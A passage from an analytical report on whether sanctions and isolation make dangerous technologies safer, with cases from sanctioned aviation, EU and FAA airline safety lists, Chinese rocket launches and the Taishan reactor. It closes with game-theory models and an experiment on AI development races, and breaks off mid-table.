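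The fourfold rise comes from counts by Aviaincident, an online channel that monitors Russian aviation. If Russian airlines had 1,000 malfunctions in both years, and the channel recorded 20 percent of them in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025, its count would have risen from 200 to 800 with no change in safety. The share recorded could grow just because the channel became better known and more crew members wrote to it. Pilots who distrust their aircraft's parts may also turn back for a warning light they once ignored, which adds an incident to the count but makes the flight safer.

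Incident counts can also fall without any improvement in safety. Crews may stop recording faults if their managers punish them for delays, and an airline that grounds a fifth of its fleet will have fewer incidents even if each flight is as risky as before. The European Commission's *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026) lists the low level of incident reporting among the problems found in its 2026 review of Libya's aviation regulator.

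War has made the Russian numbers even harder to interpret. Flight cancellations doubled in the first nine months of 2026 because drone alerts kept disrupting airports, according to The Moscow Times' *Flight Cancellations Double in Russia in First 9 Months of 2026* (2026). An analyst therefore can't use total cancellations to judge the condition of aircraft without separating those caused by drone alerts from those caused by mechanical faults.

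At least part of the reported increase is probably real. Data on groundings, which come from a different source, also suggest a severe shortage of parts, especially engines. The ban has probably made each flight somewhat riskier, but these figures can't establish that the risk has quadrupled.

### Bans with a way out

Europe and the United States also exclude airlines because of their safety records. After a series of crashes in the early 2000s involving airlines from countries including Colombia, Peru and Indonesia, the European Union created a list of banned airlines under *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005). Investigators had found that poor oversight by airlines and governments was common to the crashes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A banned airline may not fly to, from, within or over the EU, but it can still lease aircraft from an approved airline, as the European Commission's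 *EU Air Safety List* explains. The list does not stop anyone from selling parts to a banned airline.

The European Commission must tell airlines which facts it is relying on, let them read the documents and let them argue their case in person before its Air Safety Committee, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026). European experts also help banned countries improve their regulators. To get off the list, a country typically has to supply evidence of reform, host an inspection team, correct the faults the team finds and answer the committee's questions.

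The American system rates regulators instead of airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing it after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, according to an FAA order. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists eight elements that its inspectors look at, including a country's aviation laws, the training of the country's own inspectors and whether the country resolves safety problems. The FAA puts countries that meet ICAO standards in Category 1 and those that do not in Category 2, according to its *IASA Results Definitions*.

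The penalty for a Category 2 rating is mild. When the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2, the country's airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Malaysia also fell to Category 2 in 2019. Both were back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

### How Kyrgyzstan got off the list

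The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in October 2006. European experts had visited the month before and found that the Kyrgyz regulator could not enforce safety standards, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026). Most of the airlines they inspected had Kyrgyz certificates but operated mainly in other countries, where Kyrgyz inspectors would seldom see their planes.

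The reforms that ended the ban began in 2022, 16 years after it took effect. Kyrgyzstan started to reorganize its regulator, with the president's backing, and later gave it more inspectors and money. The country amended its aviation law in October 2025 and strengthened incident reporting on the European model. Between December 2025 and February 2026 the regulator reassessed every airline, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to eight.

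A European team inspected the Kyrgyz regulator and two airlines in March 2026. It found weaknesses in training, record-keeping, and the supervision of tests that look for hidden cracks without damaging the part. By the committee's hearing on May 20, the regulator reported that it had dealt with 19 of the team's 23 observations and seven of its 12 recommendations. In June the European Commission removed all Kyrgyz airlines from the list, according to its *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Kyrgyzstan must keep reporting to the committee, and European inspectors will give its aircraft priority during airport checks.

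The prospect of flying to Europe was probably one motive. Before the ban ended, the state airport company had agreed to buy two Airbuses, and its chairman promised flights to Germany as soon as they arrived. But the same prospect had existed since 2006, so the chance to get the ban lifted seems to have mattered only once the government wanted to take it.

Thirteen airlines also lost their certificates, which would improve Kyrgyzstan's average even if the others had changed nothing. Suppose the eight surviving airlines had one accident per million flights, the other 13 had four, and all flew equally often. Closing the 13 would cut the national rate from about 2.9 to 1. Passengers would be safer, but the drop would not be evidence that any airline had become more careful.

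Other countries have found the process harder. The EU banned Armenia's airlines in 2020. An inspection in September 2025 led to a plan of corrections, but the European Commission still found important gaps in it that winter. Progress can also be reversed. The EU banned Angola's national airline, TAAG, in 2007, relaxed the ban in 2009 and removed the last restrictions in 2019, according to the Commission. By November 2024 serious problems had put TAAG under closer European supervision again, and an audit in April 2026 found 12 new faults.

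### Did conditional bans make flying safer?

The evidence that these bans reduced accidents is weaker than the evidence that they changed regulators. AeroSafety World (2010) reported that some banned airlines admitted, in an early review of the list, that their safety had fallen short. The European Commission (2019) concluded that the list's benefits outweighed its costs, but the Commission was evaluating its own list, and its conclusion does not establish that banned countries had fewer crashes. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, studied what the American downgrade cost Malaysia's economy. That cost helps explain why a government would want its rating back, but it is not evidence about accidents.

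The figures for IATA's voluntary safety audit look more impressive. Petersen (2023), in *Which airlines have the lowest accident rates?*, reports that airlines that passed the audit have had 1.40 accidents per million sectors since 2005, compared with 3.49 for other airlines. Petersen credits the audit with lowering the rate, but some of the gap must have another cause, because well-run airlines are more likely to apply for the audit and to pass it.

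The same problem affects any comparison between conditional bans and the sanctions on Iran and Russia. Countries leave the European list because they chose to reform, so successful cases like Kyrgyzstan are not a fair sample of the countries Europe has banned. After the June 2026 update, the list still covered 154 airlines, and 16 countries had regulators that the EU considered inadequate. Conditional bans are also much milder. An airline that loses its routes to Europe can still buy new engines, so it may stay safer than an Iranian airline even if it never tries to get off the list.

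With those reservations, the cases support distinguishing bans that punish a country from bans it can end by becoming safer. Kyrgyzstan hired inspectors and closed weak airlines because the EU had told it what was wrong and was willing to check the fixes. Iran and Russia could take the same steps and still be unable to buy parts, since those bans depend on Iran's nuclear program and Russia's war. The parts bans give airlines no added reason to be careful, and they make careful maintenance more expensive.

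Some airlines are under both kinds of ban. The EU's June 2026 list included 22 Russian airlines and Iran Aseman, and it restricted Iran Air, according to Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*. The EU had banned Iran Aseman in December 2016, while the sanctions were relaxed, so it had identified a dangerous airline more than a year before the airline's turboprop hit the mountain. The EU banned most of the Russian airlines in 2022 for flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates. To get off the list, they would need maintenance and documents that Airbus and Boeing are no longer allowed to provide.

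## China's rockets and the Taishan reactor under American restrictions

China's Long March rockets failed far less often after the United States tightened its space restrictions in 1999 than in the mid-1990s, but the improvement had begun more than two years before the tightening, after a crash that American engineers helped investigate. Unlike Europe's list of banned airlines, the restrictions offered China nothing in return for better safety.

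### The crash of Intelsat 708

At about 3 a.m. on February 15, 1996, the first Long March 3B took off from Xichang, an inland launch site in Sichuan province. It carried Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by the American company Loral. The satellite's owner, the international consortium Intelsat, had reportedly agreed to pay $56 million for the launch, about half the price of a European one, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The rocket tipped over before it cleared the tower, flew roughly parallel to the ground and hit a hillside after 22 seconds. Controllers could not have blown it up in the first 15 seconds, because the self-destruct system stayed off to protect the launch site.

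China's launch company first confirmed four deaths, Flight International reported, and soon raised the toll to six dead and 57 injured. Many people in the West did not believe the official count. Israeli television broadcast smuggled video of flattened houses, and some reports put the death toll as high as 500. Bruce Campbell, an American safety engineer at Xichang, recalled seeing dozens or perhaps hundreds of people outside the main gate the night before the launch, according to The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)*.

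The higher death tolls are probably wrong. Chen, in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)*, notes that the only large village near the impact, Mayelin, probably had between 500 and 1,000 residents then. Five hundred deaths would have equaled at least half its population, yet by 2010 it had grown to about 1,600. Chen considers hundreds of deaths very unlikely but cannot confirm that only six people died.

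The launch center had an evacuation plan but did not enforce it strictly. It asked residents within 2.5 kilometers to leave and those up to 6 kilometers away to gather in open spaces, according to China in Space's *Intelsat-708*. Four members of the launch crew stayed in a building about 200 meters from where the rocket hit, and at least one died.

### How foreign reviewers changed the diagnosis

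The fault was in the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that senses the rocket's orientation. On February 27 the state launch company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, blamed a broken wire in the unit's inner frame. Insurers had already paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures, so they refused to cover the next satellite until independent experts had reviewed the investigation.

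Great Wall asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to lead the review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and Germany's Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts. They met in California and Beijing in April and May. The fullest account of their work is a chapter of the Cox Committee's later report to the US House of Representatives, available on GovInfo.

The reviewers objected that a broken wire in the inner frame did not explain all the data the rocket had radioed back. They identified two other places where the fault could be, including a second frame, the follow-up frame, and recommended testing all three. During the Beijing meetings, Great Wall had rejected the follow-up frame as a cause. It received the reviewers' report on May 10, began testing that frame around May 20 and finished a month later. The tests ruled out the original explanation. A joint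 between gold and aluminum had deteriorated inside an amplifier, which stopped sending current to the follow-up frame's motor.

Chinese accounts give the foreigners less credit. In a rebuttal reproduced by FAS (1999), China disputed the Cox Committee's claim that American experts had directed the search for the fault. According to the Chinese chronology in The Space Review, engineers had a list of four possible faults by the end of March, before the reviewers met. A simulation pointed to the follow-up frame in mid-May, a few days after the reviewers' report arrived. Chinese engineers might well have found the bad joint eventually, but the report probably helped them find it sooner. An American interagency team thought this could have prevented one or more later failures, because three types of Long March rocket used the same guidance system.

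The reviewers also recommended stricter quality control, tougher tests of the electronics and backups for critical parts. They wrote that they were "very concerned" about safety at the launch site. In April 1997 the rocket's manufacturer announced 44 corrective actions, which covered every recommendation. The manufacturer's list of fixes from a year earlier, before the review, had concentrated on the inner frame and clearly matched only two of the 44. Loral denied that its participation had led to any of the improvements, but by then it was under investigation for helping China, which gave it good reason to deny this.

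### From a failure review to a broader cut-off

Nobody had obtained an American export license for the review. Loral's licenses for two upcoming launches excluded any discussion of rocket failures. In mid-May a Pentagon export analyst read about the review in a trade newspaper, and officials told Loral to stop. The reviewers canceled a third round of meetings planned for June.

American agencies disagreed about how harmful the review was. The CIA saw no risk of missile proliferation. The Defense Department called the review a serious export violation and expected it to make Chinese missiles more reliable. The interagency team doubted that China would put this guidance system in a future intercontinental missile. It worried more that Chinese engineers had learned how Western companies diagnose failures, because they could use the same method on missiles. Helping China make its warheads safer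 had raised a similar problem.

The method was largely tacit knowledge, and American law treated sharing it as an export. The State Department explained that giving a foreigner an encyclopedia article requires no license, but an experienced engineer who hands over the same article during a technical discussion may be providing a "defense service" that does. Americans could therefore hardly do a useful peer review of a Chinese rocket without government permission.

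The Cox Committee, a House select committee, submitted its findings in January 1999 and published a declassified version that May as *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999). The report's accusations about stolen warhead designs also ended the exchanges between nuclear laboratories. Loral settled with the US government in January 2002, agreeing to pay a $14 million fine and spend $6 million on compliance. In March 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million over the 1996 review and an earlier one.

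Congress had already tightened the rules. From March 1999, American satellites counted as munitions, and exporting one for launch in China became much harder. Americans also needed a license to help investigate a foreign launch failure. China largely withdrew from the commercial launch market. In 2011, Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a later law specifically allowed it.

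### Fewer failures

CSIS's *How is China Advancing its Space Launch Capabilities?* counts 323 Long March launches through 2019, including nine failures and seven partial failures. Public launch records allow that total to be divided at the last failure of the 1990s, in August 1996. The ranges allow for one early flight that is a partial failure in some lists and a success in others.

| Period | Launches | Failures and partial failures | Success rate |
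|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to August 1996 | 42 | 7–8 | 81–83% |
| October 1996 to 2019 | 281 | 8–9 | 97% |

Luck cannot explain the change. All six Long March launches in 1997 succeeded, according to Aviation Week's *China Great Wall Industries*. The chance of that at the old success rate was about one in three. But the run of successes continued until August 2009 and reached 75 launches, which would have had about a one in a million chance at the old rate.

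The rockets have remained reliable since. China Daily put the success rate for the first 600 launches, completed in October 2025, at about 97 percent. Xinhua's *China launches new satellite into space* (2026) reports that the total had reached 677 by November 11, 2026. Official figures can overstate success, though. Zhao's *Long March 2D rocket conducts 100th successful flight* (2025) reports that all 100 launches of that model succeeded, but de Selding's *China Great Wall Industry Corp* (2017) lists a Long March 2D among three rockets that had at least partly failed within ten months.

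China's launch record is the strongest evidence that an isolated program can become more reliable. But the initial recovery began before the 1999 restrictions, so they could not have caused it, and China was never as isolated as North Korea. It bought spacecraft technology from Russia in the 1990s and has worked with European scientists, and its Long March 2D rocket has carried satellites for customers in countries including Turkey, Argentina and the Netherlands.

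### Why the rockets improved

China had already learned a great deal from foreigners when the restrictions tightened. Besides the 1996 review, Hughes had given China practical insight into diagnosing launch failures, according to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*. Chinese engineers could keep using what they had learned after the Americans left. Still, not every rocket needed foreign lessons. The Long March 2D, built in Shanghai, has flown since 1992 without losing a satellite in a crash.

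In the mid-1990s, China's space officials also began requiring engineers to locate a fault, explain it, reproduce it, fix it and check other rockets for the same weakness. Aviation Week's *Chinese Long March Faces* reported major improvements to software and quality control after three of five missions had failed. The foreign reviewers had asked for some of these changes, so their influence is hard to separate from China's own reforms, but only Chinese managers could enforce the rules year after year.

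China's space program was sometimes willing to accept delays. Sixth Tone's *Why China's Aerospace Industry Needs Technological Heroes*, written by an insider, describes how China postponed the launch of its first space laboratory, Tiangong-1, by 40 days to strengthen a connecting part. During the delay, heavy rain made the storage area dangerously humid. The writer also complains that the industry later became oppressively bureaucratic. That could help explain the failures of 2016 and 2017, although one involved the Long March 5, a new and much larger rocket.

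China's rocket program was a state priority, which gave its managers the money and the motive to be careful. In 1992 China approved a program to send astronauts into space, and rockets that failed one time in six were too unreliable to carry them. Iran's airlines had neither that priority nor the means to make their own airliners.

Practice probably helped too, as it had with Soviet rockets, but it explains the later record better than the initial improvement. China Space News reports that the first 100 Long March launches took 37 years, the second 100 took seven and a half, and the third took about four. The 75 successes in a row began when China was launching only five or six a year.

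Reform and state priority therefore seem to explain most of the improvement in the rockets' reliability, with help from foreign lessons early on. Being shut out may have encouraged Chinese engineers to rely on themselves, but the rockets had already stopped failing by 1999. The later record does show that losing American contact did not undo the improvement.

### Debris on villages and boosters from orbit

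A rocket can deliver its satellite to the right orbit and still endanger people below. The Xichang launch site is far from the sea, so lower stages and boosters fall on land, some with toxic fuel still inside. In December 2013, part of a rocket carrying a Moon probe tore a hole in the roof of a farmer's granary in Hunan province, according to ABC News' *China's Space Launches Send People Below Running for Cover* (2013). MIT Technology Review's *A falling rocket booster just completely flattened a building in China* (2019) reported that a booster crushed a building in November 2019. Officials had warned 14 villages before that launch, according to Space Australia.

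In June 2024, villagers in southwestern China ran from what appeared to be a falling rocket booster trailing yellow smoke, according to CNN's *Suspected Chinese rocket debris seen falling over village after launch, video shows*. The rocket was launching a satellite that China had developed with France, so working with a Western partner had not kept debris away from villages.

Geography and old military decisions explain more of the difference in where countries' rocket stages fall than access to foreign technology does. China built its inland launch sites during the Cold War, when it wanted them far from coasts that an enemy could attack. The United States launches mainly from its coasts and drops stages in the ocean or lands them for reuse. Russia has long dropped stages on land after launches from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, including on flights that carried American astronauts.

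China has since opened a coastal site at Wenchang, on Hainan, which completed its 50th launch in July 2026, ten years after it began operating, according to *China's Wenchang Spacecraft Launch Site logs its 50th launch mission* (2026). Long March rockets launched 377 times between March 2019 and November 2026, so Wenchang can have handled at most 13 percent of those launches. A newer commercial site nearby has taken some of the rest. China evidently had the technology to launch over the sea but continued to use its inland sites heavily.

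The Long March 5B threatened people much farther away. On most large rockets, the biggest stage falls back before reaching orbit, so controllers can predict where it will land. The 5B's core stage, which weighs about 20 tons, reaches orbit and later falls wherever atmospheric drag brings it down. This happened four times between 2020 and 2022. Debris from the first flight apparently landed in villages in Côte d'Ivoire, and Spain briefly closed part of its airspace before the last re-entry.

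Exclusion may have contributed indirectly to the uncontrolled reentries. American opposition had kept China out of the International Space Station, and China used the 5B to launch the large modules of its own station. But China had planned its own station since 1992, and engineers could have added a way to steer the rocket stages into an empty part of the ocean, though this would have made the rocket heavier and more expensive.

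Western programs have also taken such risks. Skylab, an American space station weighing more than 70 tons, scattered debris over Australia in 1979. In February 2025, part of a SpaceX rocket came down in Poland after its controlled descent failed. Still, Western practice has become stricter for the largest objects, while China let the 5B fall uncontrolled again after other governments had complained. Chinese managers were very careful about getting payloads into orbit but put less weight on the safety of people under the flight path, who had little influence over the program.

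Foreign customers had given China one reason to take that risk more seriously. Loral's president said he had allowed Lim to lead the 1996 review because of serious safety problems at the launch site. After the crash, China moved one village to a site eight kilometers from the launch pad, and Chen dates a stricter evacuation rule to 1998. When American satellites stopped coming, China lost customers who could refuse to return to an unsafe site. Those customers probably would not have demanded much protection for villages hundreds of kilometers away.

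### Damaged fuel at Taishan

In 2021 American restrictions affected a reactor at Taishan, a nuclear plant in Guangdong province that had a Western partner. China General Nuclear (CGN), a state company, owned 51 percent of the plant, the French utility EDF owned 30 percent, and a provincial company owned the rest. EDF's subsidiary Framatome had designed the reactor, a large French model called the EPR, and was helping to run it. Some of the metal tubes that hold the fuel had developed leaks, and radioactive gas was building up in the cooling water.

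CGN was on the US Entity List. Under a separate 2018 policy, the US Energy Department would also normally refuse to let American nuclear technology go to CGN, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Framatome therefore had to ask the department's permission to use American technical help at Taishan. Nuclear Engineering International questioned why Framatome needed American help, since the United States had no experience with the EPR. One possible reason is that Framatome has a large American business, whose engineers are subject to US law wherever the reactor is.

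Framatome applied for US permission to help the plant on June 3. On June 8 it asked for a faster decision, warning of "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". On June 14 it said publicly that the plant was operating within its safety limits. Framatome may have worded the warning to fit the rules, because an imminent radiological threat was one of only two grounds for permission, according to CNN's report, carried by WTOP as *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021). A supplier that can send help only by declaring an emergency has a reason to declare one, which makes it harder for other governments to judge how bad the problem is.

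CNN obtained the letters and publicized the problem. CGN had said on June 13 that the plant was normal. On June 16 China's environment ministry gave the first official explanation, according to S&P Global's *China's Taishan-1 reactor has five damaged fuel rods* (2021). The ministry estimated that about five of more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged and said no radioactivity had leaked outside. World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1* cites an international average of about 14 leaks per million rods. Taishan's rate was roughly six times that, but operators often keep a reactor running with a few leaking rods.

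More seriously, Framatome claimed in its memo that the Chinese regulator had more than doubled a limit on radiation outside the plant so that the reactor could keep running. The regulator replied that it had only approved a limit on gas in the cooling water, and that this had nothing to do with radiation outside. Both sides may have been describing the same change, since gas in the cooling water affects how much a plant may later release. Outsiders could not settle the matter without the regulator's documents.

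As an owner, EDF was in a stronger position than a foreign critic. It called for a special board meeting, and after the board met on July 22, EDF said it would have shut the reactor down in France. CGN insisted that the reactor could continue to run safely but took it offline on July 30, more than seven weeks after Framatome's urgent memo. Neither side announced that American permission had been decisive.

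The reactor restarted in August 2022. CGN did not disclose the cause of the damage, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese EPR resumes power supply after extended outage*, but EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* attributed it to mechanical wear that inspectors had found on parts of the fuel assemblies. EDF had also seen this wear in several French reactors. It then proposed about 60 reinforced fuel assemblies for its own new EPR at Flamanville, in Normandy. Because the two countries shared the Taishan plant and its data, the problem there helped to protect the French reactor.

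The American restriction delayed Framatome by at least several days, which could have mattered much more in a fast-moving accident. It also had an accidental benefit, because Framatome's request for permission produced the letters that CNN obtained. Without them, the Chinese government might have waited longer to explain. The United States has since used nuclear parts as leverage in disputes unrelated to safety. In June 2025 it suspended licenses for equipment bound for Chinese nuclear plants, probably in retaliation for China's delays in licensing rare-earth metal exports, according to *US Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Parts Shipments to China* (Zaidi and Kagy, 2025).

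## Models and an experiment on competitors who fall behind

A government that isolates a rival usually wants the rival to fall further behind. The historical cases are weak evidence of how being behind affects caution, because the programs that fell behind also lost parts, money and advisers. Game theorists have studied this effect on its own, using mathematical models of technology races, and two researchers have tested it on paid volunteers.

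In most of these models, safety precautions slow a competitor down, so it can gain ground by taking risks. The models differ on whether a competitor that falls further behind takes more or fewer risks.

### When a wider gap makes the race safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI and noted that the model also fits other technologies. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

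A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The gap in capability between the top two teams is Δ.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader chooses safety level s. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e, the highest level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

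Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also worked out the laggard's choice, which is 1 − e times the leader's. With enmity at 0.5, a small gap and a large one give these results:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Laggard's capability | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gap, Δ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Leader's safety, Δ/e | 0.2 | 0.8 |
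| Laggard's safety | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | 20% |

In both columns the two scores are equal, and under the model's rules the leader wins ties. With the small gap, the leader might prefer a safety level of 0.6, but the laggard could then overtake it with a level just under 0.5 and expect a payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. The leader has to cut its safety level to prevent this. With the large gap, the laggard would have to take so much risk to overtake that the leader can be careful and still win.

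In this model, pushing a rival further behind makes both sides more careful. The rival's expected payoff even rises, from 0.1 to 0.4, because a disaster becomes less likely.

But isolation may also make the rival more hostile. If the gap doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4 and the chance of disaster at 60 percent.

The result assumes that the leader always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The second assumption is a poor fit for most technologies that governments have tried to restrict. Pakistan's Karachi reactor could have had an accident no matter which country led the world in nuclear power. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when the loser's safety matters too, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. With enmity at 0.9, if both sides' safety counts equally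 and neither side knows its own capability, they may choose as little as 55 percent of the safety they otherwise would.

Isolation can also change the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make a race more dangerous in most situations. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) starts from a scenario in which three equal AI companies have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and calculates that two would have a 53 percent chance. The figures depend on assumed inputs, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals. Isolation reduces the number of competitors only if the isolated country gives up, and it can instead increase the number by leading countries to develop the technology themselves. Iran has cited France's refusal to supply uranium as a reason for building its own enrichment plants.

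### Laggards who gamble

The answer changes if a laggard can win by using a technology before fully understanding it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states that learn about a dangerous technology in steps. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it knows more. The most powerful version a state can build is riskier than a weaker version that it understands better. In one illustration, the chance of disaster is 11 percent each time a state deploys its most powerful version and 1 percent each time it deploys the version one step below.

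A laggard that deploys immediately takes the 11 percent risk. If it waited until it caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful at a risk of 1 percent. This is why a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader.

A simplified calculation shows when a laggard would gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose unless it deploys now. Deploying wins the race with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise the rival wins. Let the harm to the laggard be 1 from a disaster and e from losing the race. The expected harm is e if it waits and d + e(1 − w − d) if it deploys, so deploying is the better choice for the laggard if e(w + d) is greater than d.

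If the chance of disaster is 10 percent and enmity is 0.6, a laggard with a 5 percent chance of winning should wait, because 0.6 × (0.05 + 0.10) is 0.09, which is less than 0.10. With a 30 percent chance of winning, it should gamble, because 0.6 × (0.30 + 0.10) is 0.24, which is more than 0.10. If enmity were 0.2, even the laggard with a 30 percent chance would wait, because 0.2 × 0.40 is 0.08.

The full model gives a similar result. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard is dangerous when it is both very hostile and capable enough to have a real chance. The leader may then rush as well, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

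Isolation could therefore have opposite effects depending on how far it sets a rival back. A country level with its rival might start to gamble if restrictions put it slightly behind, but give up if they put it far behind. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that governments should widen or narrow the gap, since reducing enmity may work better.

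Stafford and colleagues disagree with Armstrong and colleagues because their models differ in how a race ends. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader knows exactly how much risk the laggard would have to take and can always stay in front. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard can deploy at any time and has some chance of winning however advanced its rival is. That seems realistic for a new weapon, which a country can use before it is perfected. It is less realistic for a power reactor, because a country gains nothing by switching one on early.

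A newer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives a third answer. Two companies develop a technology while knowledge of how to make it safe improves at a steady rate. In one pattern of behavior that the paper studies, the company behind always goes at full speed. The leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is known to be safe, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The laggard's recklessness does no harm in the model because the danger depends only on the more advanced company. In reality, a laggard can have accidents with technology that others have already mastered.

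### What rivals know about each other

Isolation also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more could increase the danger. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more, compared with risk-taking, in deciding who wins. For two teams with μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

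| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% |

Two teams that know they are close in capability push each other into taking risks. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only when they are weak, so a disaster is likely only if both are weak.

Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this ranking can change if luck plays a part. In their model, a state whose score is higher by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent if m is 10. Races with a high m are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In one simulation, states were safer knowing each other's capabilities when m was below about 6, and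 safer knowing only their own when it was higher.

When luck matters a lot, openness helps mainly because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to cut corners. A state that knows only that it is weak may take risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. A wide gap may therefore do little for safety if the isolated country does not know how far behind it is.

Secrecy can also make the side that is ahead think it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This shows that a mistaken belief can speed up a race, but missile counts are not evidence of how carefully either side built them.

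Their other historical examples also fit loosely. They use South Africa's nuclear program to illustrate a small gap with a capable leader, although it built only six simple bombs while the superpowers had thousands of far more powerful ones.

### When computing power costs more

Restrictions on chip exports make compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models, more expensive for the country they target. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied how the price of compute affects what developers spend on safety. Each developer buys some compute for performance (P) and some for safety (S), with these results:

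- performance = B × P^β
- safety = A × S^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster.

If two identical developers pay the same price, more expensive compute makes them safer only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a price rise leads a developer to halve both purchases. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster improve from 4 to about 5.7, or an 85 percent chance. The developer does less safety work, but its weaker system needs much less of it. If θ is 0, the odds fall to about 2.8, or a 74 percent chance.

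The value of θ for advanced AI is unknown. It may even be negative for some products, since few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe.

Export controls raise the price of compute for only one side, so they also change the gap between competitors. Jensen and colleagues studied the opposite policy, a subsidy for one developer. In their model, a large enough subsidy can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired, because nobody else can compete and the favored developer can be careful without losing its lead. But this assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that wanted more powerful AI for its own sake might spend its cheap compute on performance instead of safety.

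A moderate subsidy can reduce safety. The paper compares two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halves the price of compute for one of them. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the stronger one was worse for safety than helping the weaker one, because the wider gap pushed the weaker developer to cut corners. At higher values of θ, helping the stronger developer was better because it relieved the pressure on that developer. At the highest values, subsidizing neither was best.

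If only the winner could cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer was better whenever θ was above −1. These results were checked by computer for many combinations of values but not proved.

If controls work like subsidies in reverse, a partial control could be worse for safety than either free trade or a complete cutoff. The comparison is not exact, because a subsidy increases the total compute in the race and a control reduces it.

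### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in the round, whatever the opponent did. After five rounds, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

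Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. The risk rose the more often a player chose Unsafe. For a player who chose it every time, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a person's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the 60 and 90 percent groups each chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. The figure was 64 percent in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later because people had not behaved as the original model predicted.

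The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. Their two fullest models differ in whether they include a player's choice in the first round. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe choices became more likely:

| Predictor | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
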